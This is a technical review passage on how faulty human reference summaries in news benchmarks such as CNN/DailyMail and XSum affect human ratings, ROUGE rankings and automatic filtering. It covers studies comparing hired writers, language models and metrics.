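In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) extended the test to XSum and to ten large language models. They took 100 articles from each dataset's validation set and had three crowdworkers judge whether each summary was faithful and score its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The best system overall was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The study also included PEGASUS, which had been trained on each dataset's references.

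| Summary | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

With 100 articles, the margin of error on the references' faithfulness is at most about 0.07 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.10 for XSum, so chance can't explain the gaps between the references and Instruct Davinci. The ratings imply that 16% of CNN/DailyMail references and 63% of XSum references are unfaithful, fairly close to the 18% to 25% and 55% to 77% that the hand audits found. This is some reason to trust the crowdworkers, at least when they judge whether an article supports its summary.

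The references did badly even against weak systems. On CNN/DailyMail, 15 of the 18 model set-ups scored higher than the references for coherence, and 14 scored higher for relevance. One reference, for a story about a £140,000 handbag, begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store". It names the brand, Hermes, only in its last sentence, which lists two celebrity fans. Instruct Davinci's summary starts with the bag, the brand and the price.

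XSum's references are rated nearly a point higher for coherence than CNN/DailyMail's, but lower for faithfulness. Each is a single sentence by a journalist, so there are no bullets to join. Their faithfulness rating is only 0.37 because the raters saw the articles without that sentence. The rating is fair for the article-summary pair, but it doesn't measure the BBC's accuracy.

The low relevance score on XSum is harder to explain, because an opening sentence normally contains the main news. Zhang and colleagues used SummEval's definitions, under which raters should mark a summary down for excess information. Raters who noticed an unsupported name may have penalised it under both faithfulness and relevance. If so, the two scores partly measure the same fault.

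### References as examples in prompts

A benchmark's own article-summary pairs are the obvious examples to put in a language model's prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned GPT-3 models both with no examples in the prompt and with five pairs from the training set. The table shows the share of summaries that raters considered faithful.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail: no examples | Five examples | XSum: no examples | Five examples |
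|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Instruct Ada | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

On XSum, giving Instruct Davinci five reference summaries as examples took it from almost always faithful to unfaithful in nearly a quarter of cases, while its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. The model evidently learned to write a single polished sentence, like a BBC introduction, and to include facts from outside the article. On CNN/DailyMail, where far fewer references contain unsupported content, the examples made little difference to faithfulness.

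The size of the drop may not be typical. To save space in the prompt, Zhang and colleagues chose example articles of only 50 to 150 tokens, and Gilhuly and Shahzad found that summaries of very short BBC articles are especially likely to contain facts missing from the article. Longer examples might have done less harm. Zhang and colleagues also picked the XSum examples by hand, because random sampling sometimes produced articles that preprocessing had made unreadable.

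Examples were still useful to models without instruction tuning. Without them, the largest ordinary GPT-3 model often wrote irrelevant text instead of a summary. Five CNN/DailyMail examples raised its faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99 and its relevance from 3.50 to 4.34. On XSum, examples raised its coherence from 2.78 to 4.69 but lowered its faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.69. Even a poor reference shows a model what kind of text to write, but a model that can already summarise on request gains little from the example and can pick up its faults.

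### How a model can be rated above its training data

Raters preferred summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS to the CNN/DailyMail references, even though all three models learned to summarise the articles by imitating those references. This can happen because a trained model writes the summary to which it assigns the highest probability given the article, and many of the references' faults are hard to predict from the article. For example, one reference has an extra name, another has a link to football news, and a third leaves out the main event because the headline covered it. The most probable summary will usually have none of these faults.

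When most references share a fault, the model learns it. This would explain why PEGASUS scored 0.97 for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.57 on XSum. Both scores are well above those of the references, but on XSum PEGASUS still scored far below Instruct Davinci, which had no examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that low ratings for models like PEGASUS may reflect bad training data more than a bad method, and that PEGASUS might do much better after training on good summaries.

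Copying from the article also helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that 69% of the two-word sequences in T5's summaries also occur in the article, compared with 37% for the references. Copied sentences are nearly always faithful and usually fluent, which also helps Lead-3. But copying alone is not enough to beat the references, since OpenAI's own model, trained on the same highlights, copied 66% of its two-word sequences and scored slightly below them.

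### Summaries by hired writers

These ratings don't show that the models summarised better than people can, because the people who wrote the highlights were doing a different job. Zhang and colleagues therefore hired six freelance writers through Upwork. The writers had experience writing blog posts, product descriptions or introductions to web pages, and had done well in a trial round of five articles.

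Three writers summarised each of 50 articles per dataset, which produced 300 summaries. They were told to use about 50 words and to write as if for a newsletter that keeps readers up to date. Writers spent 12 to 15 minutes on each article and earned $4 for it. For XSum, the writers received the full article, including the opening sentence that the dataset leaves out.

Crowdworkers then rated 100 randomly chosen new summaries on the same criteria as before. The averages in the table cover both datasets and come from Zhang and colleagues' 2023 preprint.

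| Summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Reference | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The last two rows differ slightly from the averages of the separate dataset ratings in the same preprint, which are 0.98, 4.28 and 4.44 for Instruct Davinci and 0.605, 3.67 and 3.47 for the references. The differences are far too small to affect the result. Freelance writers who spent twelve to fifteen minutes on a summary produced much better ones than the stored references, and about as good as the model's.

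This comparison between writers and model is a little uneven because the model's ratings came from the earlier round, in which it wrote three sentences for CNN/DailyMail and one for XSum. For a closer test, Zhang and colleagues had the model write new summaries to match the writers' in length. It kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked for 25 words to get about 50. The writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0. Six annotators, one of whom had also written summaries for the study, then compared the same 100 pairs without knowing which summary was which.

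The two sets of summaries differ in style. Instruct Davinci's summaries have a coverage of 0.92 and a density of 12.1, so they are largely long copied passages. The writers' summaries have a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.07. In ten pairs that Zhang and colleagues analysed by hand, the writers never copied a whole sentence and paraphrased much more often than the model did. The annotators found the writers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time, although Zhang and colleagues had expected rewording to fit more facts into 50 words.

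On overall preference, the annotators split evenly between the writers and the model, but they hardly agreed on individual pairs (alpha was 0.07, compared with 0.32 for informativeness). An even split can arise even when every annotator has a preference, for example if three choose the writers 60% of the time and the other three choose the model 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that individual annotators did have stable preferences of this kind. The annotator who had also worked as a writer wrote in an abstractive style but preferred the model's more extractive summaries 57% of the time.

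With only six annotators, a different group could easily have shifted the average in favour of either source. The even split shows that neither source was clearly better to most readers, but not that the two were equally good. Better references would also have a limited effect, since some readers will prefer a system's summary even to a carefully written one.

### Comparisons with current models

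Instruct Davinci dates from 2022, and the other systems in these tests are as old or older. The comparison with Lead-3 is not out of date, however, because the first three sentences of a 2015 news story are the same today. Any current model that summarises news better than Lead-3 should also beat the CNN/DailyMail highlights.

Models seemed for a time to be overtaking human summaries in general, but a more recent study favours the human references. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more fluent and more factual summaries than the human references, including on new evaluation data. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested much stronger models. Their raters saw the human reference and summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 in random order, and did not know that a person had written one of the six. They ranked the human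 reference above each model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases. The reference scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude for coherence.

This does not restore confidence in the older news benchmarks, because Liu and colleagues tested neither CNN/DailyMail nor XSum. Their references include editors' synopses of Chinese novels and the European Union's official summaries of its laws, which people wrote to summarise those texts. This difference in purpose from the older benchmarks' references may matter more than the difference in models.

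Their one news dataset, DiverseSumm, needs particular caution. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built its references as sets of questions and answers that show where ten news reports differ. Liu and colleagues instead describe the dataset as combining several articles on one event into a single summary. GPT-3.5 generated the questions and extracted the answers, and people only checked them, so a high rating for these references would not show that people summarise news better than models.

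A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem. They hired people to write new summaries without AI tools, 24 for each dataset, following the same instructions as the models. On DiverseSumm, these summaries scored above the models' average by 0.44 points for informativeness and 0.38 for faithfulness, but 0.08 below it for coherence. The sample is small, but the experiment is the closest recent counterpart to Zhang and colleagues' test with hired writers.

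Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because they asked for one overall preference, in which fluency can hide missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' raters scored faithfulness and relevance separately and still rated the model as equal to the writers or slightly better. Liu and colleagues' own win rates also come from overall rankings.

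The task and the working conditions probably matter too. Zhang and colleagues' writers summarised one article in about 15 minutes. The writers Liu and colleagues hired had up to two hours and could look things up, and on DiverseSumm they had to combine ten articles. The human advantage also seems to grow with source length. On SciNews, a dataset of research papers, the human lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 for the longest third. For a single short news story, the human advantage over current models may therefore be small.

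Hiding the labels may not keep raters from recognising human writing. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), doctors compared an expert's summaries with those of three models. They identified the human-written one in 64% of responses and made it their first choice in 52%. Raters who can tell the difference may favour or penalise a summary for its origin, so it is worth asking them to guess which summary is human after they finish rating.

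Replacing the raters with language models would make the test cheap enough to run on a whole benchmark, but studies disagree on how these judges treat human writing. When Liu and colleagues used their five models as judges, excluding each model's vote on its own summaries, the judges preferred the human reference in 70% to 95% of pairs. Yet *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that its judges, which included smaller models such as Gemma 3 and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral, rarely chose the human summary. They favoured the generated summary most strongly when it shared few words with the human one. A judge like that would rate almost any reference below a system's summary, whether or not the reference was faulty. Before using a model for this test, researchers should check that it prefers human summaries that readers are known to prefer.

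## How reference summaries change scores and rankings

A faulty reference summary affects a comparison between systems only if it shifts some systems' scores more than others'. The constructed example below uses the article about Archibald, which omits the cyclist's first name and the race's name and location.

Suppose the reference summary is "Katie Archibald won omnium gold in Paris". A system that uses only details from the article produces "Archibald won the event". Two of its words match the reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 2/4, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.36. Another system guesses at details and produces "Katie Archibald won omnium gold in Berlin". Six of its seven words match, so its F1 is 0.86, although the city is wrong and most of the other details are not in the article either. Adding "in Berlin" raises F1 slightly because "in" matches the reference.

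The table also shows how the same summaries score against a reference that someone could have written from the article alone, "Archibald dominated the event and won".

| System's summary | ROUGE-1 F1, original reference | ROUGE-1 F1, reference written from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Archibald won the event | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Katie Archibald won omnium gold | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Katie Archibald won omnium gold in Berlin | 0.86 | 0.31 |

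Changing the reference reverses the order of the three summaries. Whether this happens across a whole test set depends on how many references are faulty. If a share f of them is faulty, one system's average lead over another is

lead = (1 − f) × lead on sound references + f × lead on faulty references

Suppose a faithful system outscores a guessing system by one point on the sound references. If a fraction f of the references are faulty, the guessing system draws level overall when it leads by (1 − f) ÷ f points on the faulty ones. Tejaswin and colleagues found a fault rate of 18% in CNN/DailyMail, where the guessing system would therefore need a lead of 4.6 points. On XSum, it would need only 0.8 points at the 55% rate they found, or 0.3 points at the 76.9% that Maynez and colleagues found. Faulty references are therefore much more likely to change a ranking on XSum.

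### ROUGE and readers' ratings

Zhang and colleagues compared automatic metrics with their crowdworkers' ratings of 18 model set-ups on CNN/DailyMail and 17 on XSum. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking and the raters' ranking. BERTScore and BLEURT both use a neural model to compare a summary with its reference, but BLEURT's developers also trained it on human ratings. QAFactEval is designed to measure faithfulness without a reference. The last column gives the crowdworkers' ratings of the references.

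| Dataset and quality | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT | QAFactEval | Rating of the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 3.20 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 3.94 |
| XSum, faithfulness | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| XSum, coherence | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 4.13 |
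| XSum, relevance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 3.00 |

On XSum, ROUGE-L correlates negatively with faithfulness. In more than 60% of pairs, the system with the higher ROUGE-L score was less faithful. The same scores agree well with coherence, however.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the references. A reference-based metric measures how close a summary is to the reference, so it tracks the qualities the references have. XSum's references are coherent sentences full of unsupported details, and a system that writes like them will probably be coherent and unfaithful too. For each of the three qualities, ROUGE-L's correlation is higher on the dataset whose references the crowdworkers rated higher for that quality. BERTScore shows the same pattern, so giving credit for similar words does not solve the problem.

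Two datasets are a small sample, and the results also depend on which systems were tested. Calculated from the published averages, tau between the crowdworkers' ratings of coherence and faithfulness is 0.42 on CNN/DailyMail but −0.09 on XSum. PEGASUS and most of the models with XSum references in their prompts wrote polished sentences that were often unfaithful, while Instruct Davinci without examples was less polished but almost always faithful. No metric could therefore have matched both of the crowdworkers' rankings on XSum. ROUGE-L matched the coherence ranking, and the XSum references are themselves better on coherence than on faithfulness.

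QAFactEval correlates with faithfulness at 0.55 on XSum because it compares the summary with the article, not with the reference. But it correlates with coherence at only 0.16 on both datasets, so it cannot simply replace ROUGE as a measure of overall quality.

### Rescoring with the hired writers' summaries

If poor references cause the negative correlation, better ones should remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on XSum by recalculating ROUGE-L with their freelance writers' summaries as references. They report that the correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to "much more positive", but they show this only in a plot and give no coefficient.

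The result supports their explanation, but it comes from only 50 articles and covers one metric and one quality. The writers of the new references could also include a name or place missing from the systems' input, as the original references do, because they saw each article's opening sentence and the systems did not. This should have made the new references worse for judging faithfulness, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

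Other differences between the new and original references could have contributed to the change in ranking. The writers aimed for about 50 words, whereas the original references average 23 and the systems had to write one sentence. Against a 50-word reference, a 20-word summary can score at most 57 on ROUGE-1 and a 30-word summary at most 75, so the new references favour systems that write longer sentences. In addition, up to three writers summarised each article, and scoring against several summaries can change a ranking even if none is better than the original. To isolate the effect of quality, researchers would need one new reference per article, of the same length as the original and written by someone who had seen only the text that the systems received.

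### Trained systems and prompted models

ROUGE can also be misleading for comparing different kinds of system. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, collected about 1,000 human preferences between systems. Readers preferred GPT-3's prompted summaries to those of systems trained on the benchmarks, although GPT-3's had lower ROUGE scores. Goyal and colleagues concluded that neither reference-based nor reference-free metrics could evaluate GPT-3's summaries reliably. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a study of how language models can evaluate and revise their own summaries, still cites this mismatch as a serious problem with automatic metrics.

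Zhang and colleagues also found that the two systems trained on CNN/DailyMail had the highest ROUGE-L scores on it, although raters judged Instruct Davinci's summaries more relevant.

A system trained on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's references learns their usual length, their punctuation and which details the editors tend to pick, all of which raises word overlap. A prompted model must infer these conventions from a short instruction. Training would give this advantage even if every reference were excellent, provided that they shared a recognisable style, so the advantage does not prove that the references are bad. But it does mean that a ROUGE lead over a prompted model may reflect familiarity with the dataset.

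Better references do not make different metrics agree. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) scored systems against the hired writers' summaries because the original references have known faults. They trained BART, a small model, on CNN/DailyMail summaries written by nine large language models instead of the editors' highlights. The table compares BART with two of those nine models on 54 CNN/DailyMail articles.

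| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.2 | 15.9 | 69.4 | 54.7 |
| Mistral-Large | 45.1 | 18.8 | 71.2 | 55.9 |
| BART, trained with SCURank | 44.8 | 20.5 | 70.0 | 51.7 |

BART leads GPT-4o by 4.6 points on ROUGE-2 and trails it by 3.0 on BLEURT. Length or the amount of copying may explain the difference, but familiarity with the writers' style cannot, because BART had never seen their summaries. Even after the references are replaced, the choice of metric can decide which system comes first.

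### How much people disagree about what matters

Even a good reference causes problems if it is the only one, because another good writer could have picked different facts.

Kryściński and colleagues measured how much people differ in this choice. Five crowdworkers summarised each of 100 news articles and highlighted the sentences on which they based their summaries. In a second version, the summaries had to answer three given questions about the article. The table shows the number of sentences per article that a given number of people highlighted. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences.

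| Highlighted by | Free choice | With three questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least two | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When people chose freely which sentences to highlight, a majority agreed on less than one sentence per article. These figures imply that each person highlighted about 1.6 sentences and that any two people shared only 0.37 of a sentence, or 23% of what each had chosen. Random choices would have given an overlap of about 0.15 of a sentence, so people agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. With the questions, the overlap rose to 45%.

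The figures may understate agreement about content, since news stories often repeat facts and two people can highlight different sentences that state the same one. Even so, a system that receives only the article is unlikely to choose the same points as one particular editor. Kryściński and colleagues call the task "underconstrained" and argue that a benchmark should specify what the summary is for.

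### How stable rankings are with one reference

Casola and colleagues, in *References Matter*, tested how much this variety affects rankings. Their main dataset was SummEval's 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with 11 human summaries: the original highlights and ten by crowdworkers. They scored four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the 16 older systems that SummEval's experts had rated.

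The 11 human summaries of an article differ widely. When Casola and colleagues scored each one against the other ten, an article's best and worst ROUGE-1 scores were about 35 points apart on average, while the systems' summaries spanned less than 20 points. The human summaries averaged only 28.5 on ROUGE-L, so a low score does not mean that a summary is bad.

To see what this does to a ranking, Casola and colleagues used the following procedure:

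1. Choose k of the available human summaries at random for each article.
2. Score every system against the same chosen summaries and rank the systems by their average scores.
3. Repeat this 100 times to get 100 rankings.
4. Calculate Kendall's tau for every pair of rankings and average the results.

With one reference per article, the 20 systems gave these results:

| Metric | Average tau | Lowest | Highest |
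|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | −0.27 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | −0.07 | 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation. BLEU counts matching word sequences, while METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so an average tau of 0.51 means that two ROUGE-1 rankings typically order about 47 of those pairs differently. For two BERTScore rankings, the figure is about 20. In the worst case, two ROUGE-1 rankings based on equally plausible references were almost unrelated.

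ROUGE rankings become more stable with more references per article, whether ROUGE uses the highest score across them or the average. When it used the highest, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore is with one. Averaging works better, and ROUGE-L overtook BERTScore once it averaged over more than three references. The five-to-ten figure is probably too low, because there were only 11 summaries to choose from. Any two sets of ten share at least nine summaries, so their rankings would agree closely even if ten references were not enough.

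BERTScore's advantage may not hold on other datasets. On GUMSum, a collection of 48 documents from 12 genres, BERTScore's average tau with one reference was only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-1 and 0.86 for BLEURT. However, these figures are less reliable because the test compared only four systems.

A stable metric is not necessarily a good one. Ranking systems by the length of their summaries, for example, would give the same result whatever the references were. Casola and colleagues therefore also compared the metrics with human ratings. On SummEval, correlations with the ratings of individual summaries rose as they added references. On GUMSum, where all the summaries came from language models, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlations. Kryściński and colleagues had earlier found that ROUGE's correlations with ratings on CNN/DailyMail were slightly weaker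 with five or ten references than with one. Their correlations were weak throughout, so the results of the two SummEval-style experiments differ more on whether extra references improve ROUGE than on whether it is a good guide to individual summaries.

### Why a larger test set solves only part of the problem

Casola and colleagues measured this instability on test sets of 100 articles, whereas published CNN/DailyMail scores usually average over 11,490. In a large test set, references that happen to favour system A largely cancel out those that happen to favour system B. Suppose the choice of reference shifts the gap between two systems' scores on each article with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average gap then has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point over 100 articles, but only 0.09 over 11,490.

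Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found the same effect when they varied the articles instead of the references. The tau between rankings from two random samples of 100 articles was typically 0.6 to 0.8. With samples as large as the full test set, tau was close to 1.

A change of reference is also less likely to reorder systems whose scores are far apart than systems whose scores are close. On DUC2004, a collection of 489 news articles with very short references, Casola and colleagues got an average tau of 0.99 for ROUGE-1 with one reference. They suggest that the short summaries made the rankings stable, but their four systems were also at least two ROUGE-1 points apart. On SummEval, the same four were all within 1.7 points of each other.

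A larger test set does not correct for a pattern that all the references share, such as leaving out what the headline already said. Kryściński and colleagues' study illustrates this, although they designed the experiment to measure how much systems copy from the top of an article. They scored 13 systems on the CNN/DailyMail test set, once against the highlights and once against the first three sentences of each article.

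With the highlights as references, the systems' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 39.5 to 41.6. With Lead-3 as the reference, they ranged from 52.3 to 78.7. Of the 78 pairs of systems, 34 switched order, so the two rankings were only weakly correlated (tau = 0.13). A system by Gehrmann and colleagues fell from second place to last, while See and colleagues' network rose from last to eighth.

Random variation between references cannot explain such a large change over a whole test set. The ranking depends on what kind of text the benchmark uses as a reference. Readers in two studies rated Lead-3 above the highlights, although Lead-3 is not an ideal reference because it rewards copying the opening of the article. Readers' preference for one set of references therefore does not make its ranking right or the other set's ranking wrong.

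### Scoring the highlights against crowd-written summaries

Researchers can also use the SummEval collection to compare the highlights directly with summaries that people wrote on request. Casola and colleagues treated the highlights as system output and scored them against the ten crowd-written summaries.

With one exception, the highlights scored below every system on metrics that count matching words or word sequences. They scored close to the language models on BERTScore. On BLEURT, they scored above all but one of the older systems but below all four language models.

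The low ROUGE scores show that the highlights differ from summaries people write on request, but not how much of the difference is due to poor content. The highlights are clipped bullet points, and the much better results on BERTScore and BLEURT suggest that much of the gap comes from wording.

The comparison also assumes that the crowd-written summaries are better, which Casola and colleagues did not test. They argue that the crowdworkers had clear guidelines and that ten summaries represent human choices better than one. But crowdworkers can write badly too. Kryściński and colleagues print one crowdworker's summary of a failed auction of the Yankee Stadium letters, which describes the letters as "unexpectedly not favorably considered". Having the same readers rate all 11 summaries would show whether the highlights are worse or only different.

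### Evidence that ROUGE still works

ROUGE carries some information about quality. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L put about 86% of the pairs in the same order as human raters did for relevance (tau = 0.72). When Zhang and colleagues compared only prompted language models, a ROUGE-L gap of more than 0.05 (5 points on the 100-point scale most papers use) usually meant that people also rated the higher-scoring model better.

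Some of this agreement comes from easy comparisons. The 18 set-ups included three GPT-3 models that had no instruction tuning and were given no examples. These models often failed to write a summary and had the three lowest relevance ratings. ROUGE-L probably ranked them last too, in which case tau among the other 15 would be about 0.6. In SummEval, where all the systems could at least produce a summary, Fabbri and colleagues found that tau between ROUGE and relevance was only 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.41 for ROUGE-1, even with 11 references per article.

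In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected human judgements on 25 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and found that ROUGE-2 agreed with the judgements better than newer metrics such as MoverScore did. But the judgements came from a version of the pyramid method, in which crowdworkers checked each system's summary for the facts in the reference summary, about ten on average, and did not rate it against the article.

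One reference, about a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto, yields 13 facts. BART's summary conveys seven, including the score and a player's 27th goal in the competition. It loses credit for omitting that the player led the celebrations with a megaphone, although no one assessed whether readers would need that detail. The experiment shows that ROUGE-2 is a reasonable measure of how much of the reference's content a summary contains. It could not have shown that the reference was bad, because the judges used the same reference.

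Deutsch and colleagues used both collections to examine how large a ROUGE gap must be to be meaningful. They calculated tau only for pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores on the full test set were close.

| Pairs of systems included | SummEval ratings | Bhandari and colleagues' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs less than 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Deutsch and colleagues found that the average improvement in recent papers was half a point, and at that margin ROUGE-1 was no better than chance. The judges behind the zero in the last column were counting facts from the reference itself. A half-point difference in ROUGE therefore does not even show which of two systems conveys more of the reference, and better references alone would not fix that.

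This estimate is uncertain because only about 24 of SummEval's 120 pairs were that close, and human rankings also vary. When Deutsch and colleagues drew different samples of articles, the tau between two human rankings reached only 0.80 to 0.85. They are more confident about gaps of 5 to 10 points, which usually put systems in the right order. They also expect many small gains over several years to add up to real progress, even if some of them are illusory.

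Their finding fits Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 5 points for language models. Neither result helps much when comparing a trained system with a prompted one, or when judging faithfulness on XSum, where the worse system can score much higher.

### A swap test for a reported ranking

A reader who doubts a published ranking can test how much it depends on the references by rescoring the same system summaries against new ones. This requires the systems' summaries and at least one independently written reference for each article in a sample.

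Some of this material already exists. SummEval has 16 system outputs, 11 references and expert ratings for each of 100 articles. Zhang and colleagues released their hired writers' summaries with their evaluation data. Goyal and colleagues offer outputs from four systems on 500 test articles from each of CNN, the Daily Mail, XSum and Newsroom, but a tester would have to find or write new references for these articles. The sample should come from the same dataset as the ranking, because even readers' rankings of models change between datasets, as Liu and colleagues found with five models from 2026.

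The test has five steps:

1. Score all the systems on the sample with the original references. If the order already differs from the published one, the sample may be too small or the ROUGE settings may differ.
2. Score the same outputs with the new references and the same settings. Use one new reference per article, since taking the best of three would change the number of references as well as their quality.
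3. Calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings and list the pairs of systems that changed places.
4. For each of those pairs, check whether the change is larger than chance would produce.
5. If the articles have new references by two or more writers, repeat the test with one writer's summaries in place of another's.

For the fourth step, let A and B be the two systems' scores on an article and calculate

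d = (A − B with the original reference) − (A − B with the new reference)

The average of d over all n articles is how much the new references changed the gap. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of d.

In a hypothetical example, system A leads system B by 0.8 points with the original references and trails by 1.1 with the new ones, a shift of 1.9 points. If the standard deviation of the per-article shift, s, is 12 and the sample has 100 articles, the margin of error is 2.4, so the change in ranking could be due to chance. With the same results on 160 articles, the margin would be just under 1.9 and chance would be a less likely explanation. Measuring a half-point shift with a half-point margin would take about 2,200 articles. A swap test on 100 articles can therefore expose a ranking that depends heavily on its references, but it cannot show that a half-point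 lead would hold with different ones.

The fifth step helps to separate the effect of poor references from the effect of having only one per article. If swapping one hired writer's summaries for another's reorders the systems as much as swapping the highlights for a hired writer's summaries, the main problem is that each article has a single reference. If the two writers' summaries produce similar rankings and the highlights produce a different one, the highlights differ systematically, for example in style, length or the facts they include. Reading the articles with the largest values of d should show which. In XSum, for example, the references for many of these articles may contain names that only one of the systems guessed.

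The test cannot determine which ranking is correct. If two systems change places, the tester should show readers the article and both systems' summaries, without either reference, and ask which summary is better.

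## Filtering out faulty reference summaries automatically

Filtering a benchmark's existing references is much cheaper than having people write a new one for every article. A program flags faulty references, which are deleted, and the rest are kept. The simplest filters are rules that take a few lines of code. Those that need the most computation use neural models to check whether the article supports the summary.

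### Rules for length, duplicates and copying

The rules that Choi and colleagues ran on Multi-News originally filtered reference summaries. Urlana and colleagues wrote them for TeSum, their Telugu dataset, then applied them to the Telugu parts of two scraped datasets, XL-Sum and MassiveSumm. The table shows how many article-summary pairs each rule removed, counting each pair once. The abstractivity score is low when a summary copies long passages from the article.

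| Rule | XL-Sum | MassiveSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Article or summary is empty | 2 | 5,579 |
| Whole pair is a duplicate | 0 | 10,456 |
| Another article has the same summary | 141 | 2,698 |
| Summary repeats the article's opening | 3 | 30,741 |
| Article or summary is very short | 384 | 10,399 |
| Compression below 50% | 10 | 1,641 |
| Compression above 80% | 11,920 | 46,776 |
| Abstractivity below 10 or above 80 | 227 | 6,986 |
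| Pairs left | 338 of 13,025 | 4,006 of 119,282 |

Searching for reference summaries that several articles share finds obvious faults. Seventeen XL-Sum articles have the same reference, a phrase meaning "Read these too:", and horoscope pages in MassiveSumm share a line that introduces the day's predictions.

The limit on compression removed 92% of XL-Sum because a one-sentence summary of an ordinary news story is nearly always more than 80% shorter than the story. Going by average lengths, compression is about 95% in XSum and 93% in CNN/DailyMail, so the same rule would delete most of both. The rule enforces one idea of how long a summary should be, and breaking it is weak evidence that a particular summary is faulty.

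Urlana and colleagues also had trained raters score 200 pairs from each dataset for relevance, readability and creativity. Only four XL-Sum pairs and 35 MassiveSumm pairs (17.5%) scored at least 3 out of 4 on all three. The rules kept 3.4% of MassiveSumm, so even if every pair they kept was good, they removed about four in five of the pairs the raters would have accepted. The raters' standard was demanding, because a summary had to cover at least 60% of the relevant information to score 3 for relevance, which is hard to do in one sentence.

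Milder rules delete much less. *PMIndiaSum* (2023), a dataset of headlines in Indian languages, kept 81.5% of its pairs after removing empty texts, duplicates, text in the wrong language and summaries that repeated the opening of the article. But no rule of this kind checks whether the article supports the summary, so a fluent sentence of the right length passes them all even if it contains an unsupported name.

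### Straplines in Newsroom

A strapline is a line under a headline that encourages people to read on, such as "Don't expect to be riding one by 2020". Publishers sometimes put it in the page description that Newsroom uses as the reference summary. In *Automatically Discarding Straplines to Improve Data Quality for Abstractive News Summarization*, Keleg, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) labelled 200 Newsroom references by hand, half from the New York Times and half from Time.com, all from the most abstractive part of the dataset. Straplines made up 8% of the New York Times sample and 39% of the Time.com sample, including a few that were also summaries. The boundary between straplines and summaries is blurred, and the two annotators' kappa was still only 0.55 in the second round of labelling.

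Their detector first discards noise, such as HTML, bare dates and sentences that break off. It then flags a reference as a strapline if any of six things is true:

- it starts with an imperative
- more than 35% of it is in quotation marks
- it contains a first- or second-person pronoun
- it contains a question mark or an exclamation mark
- it occurs more than once in the training data
- a neural classifier trained on clickbait recognises it

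| Source | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | 43% | 75% |
| Time.com | 73% | 68% | 64% |

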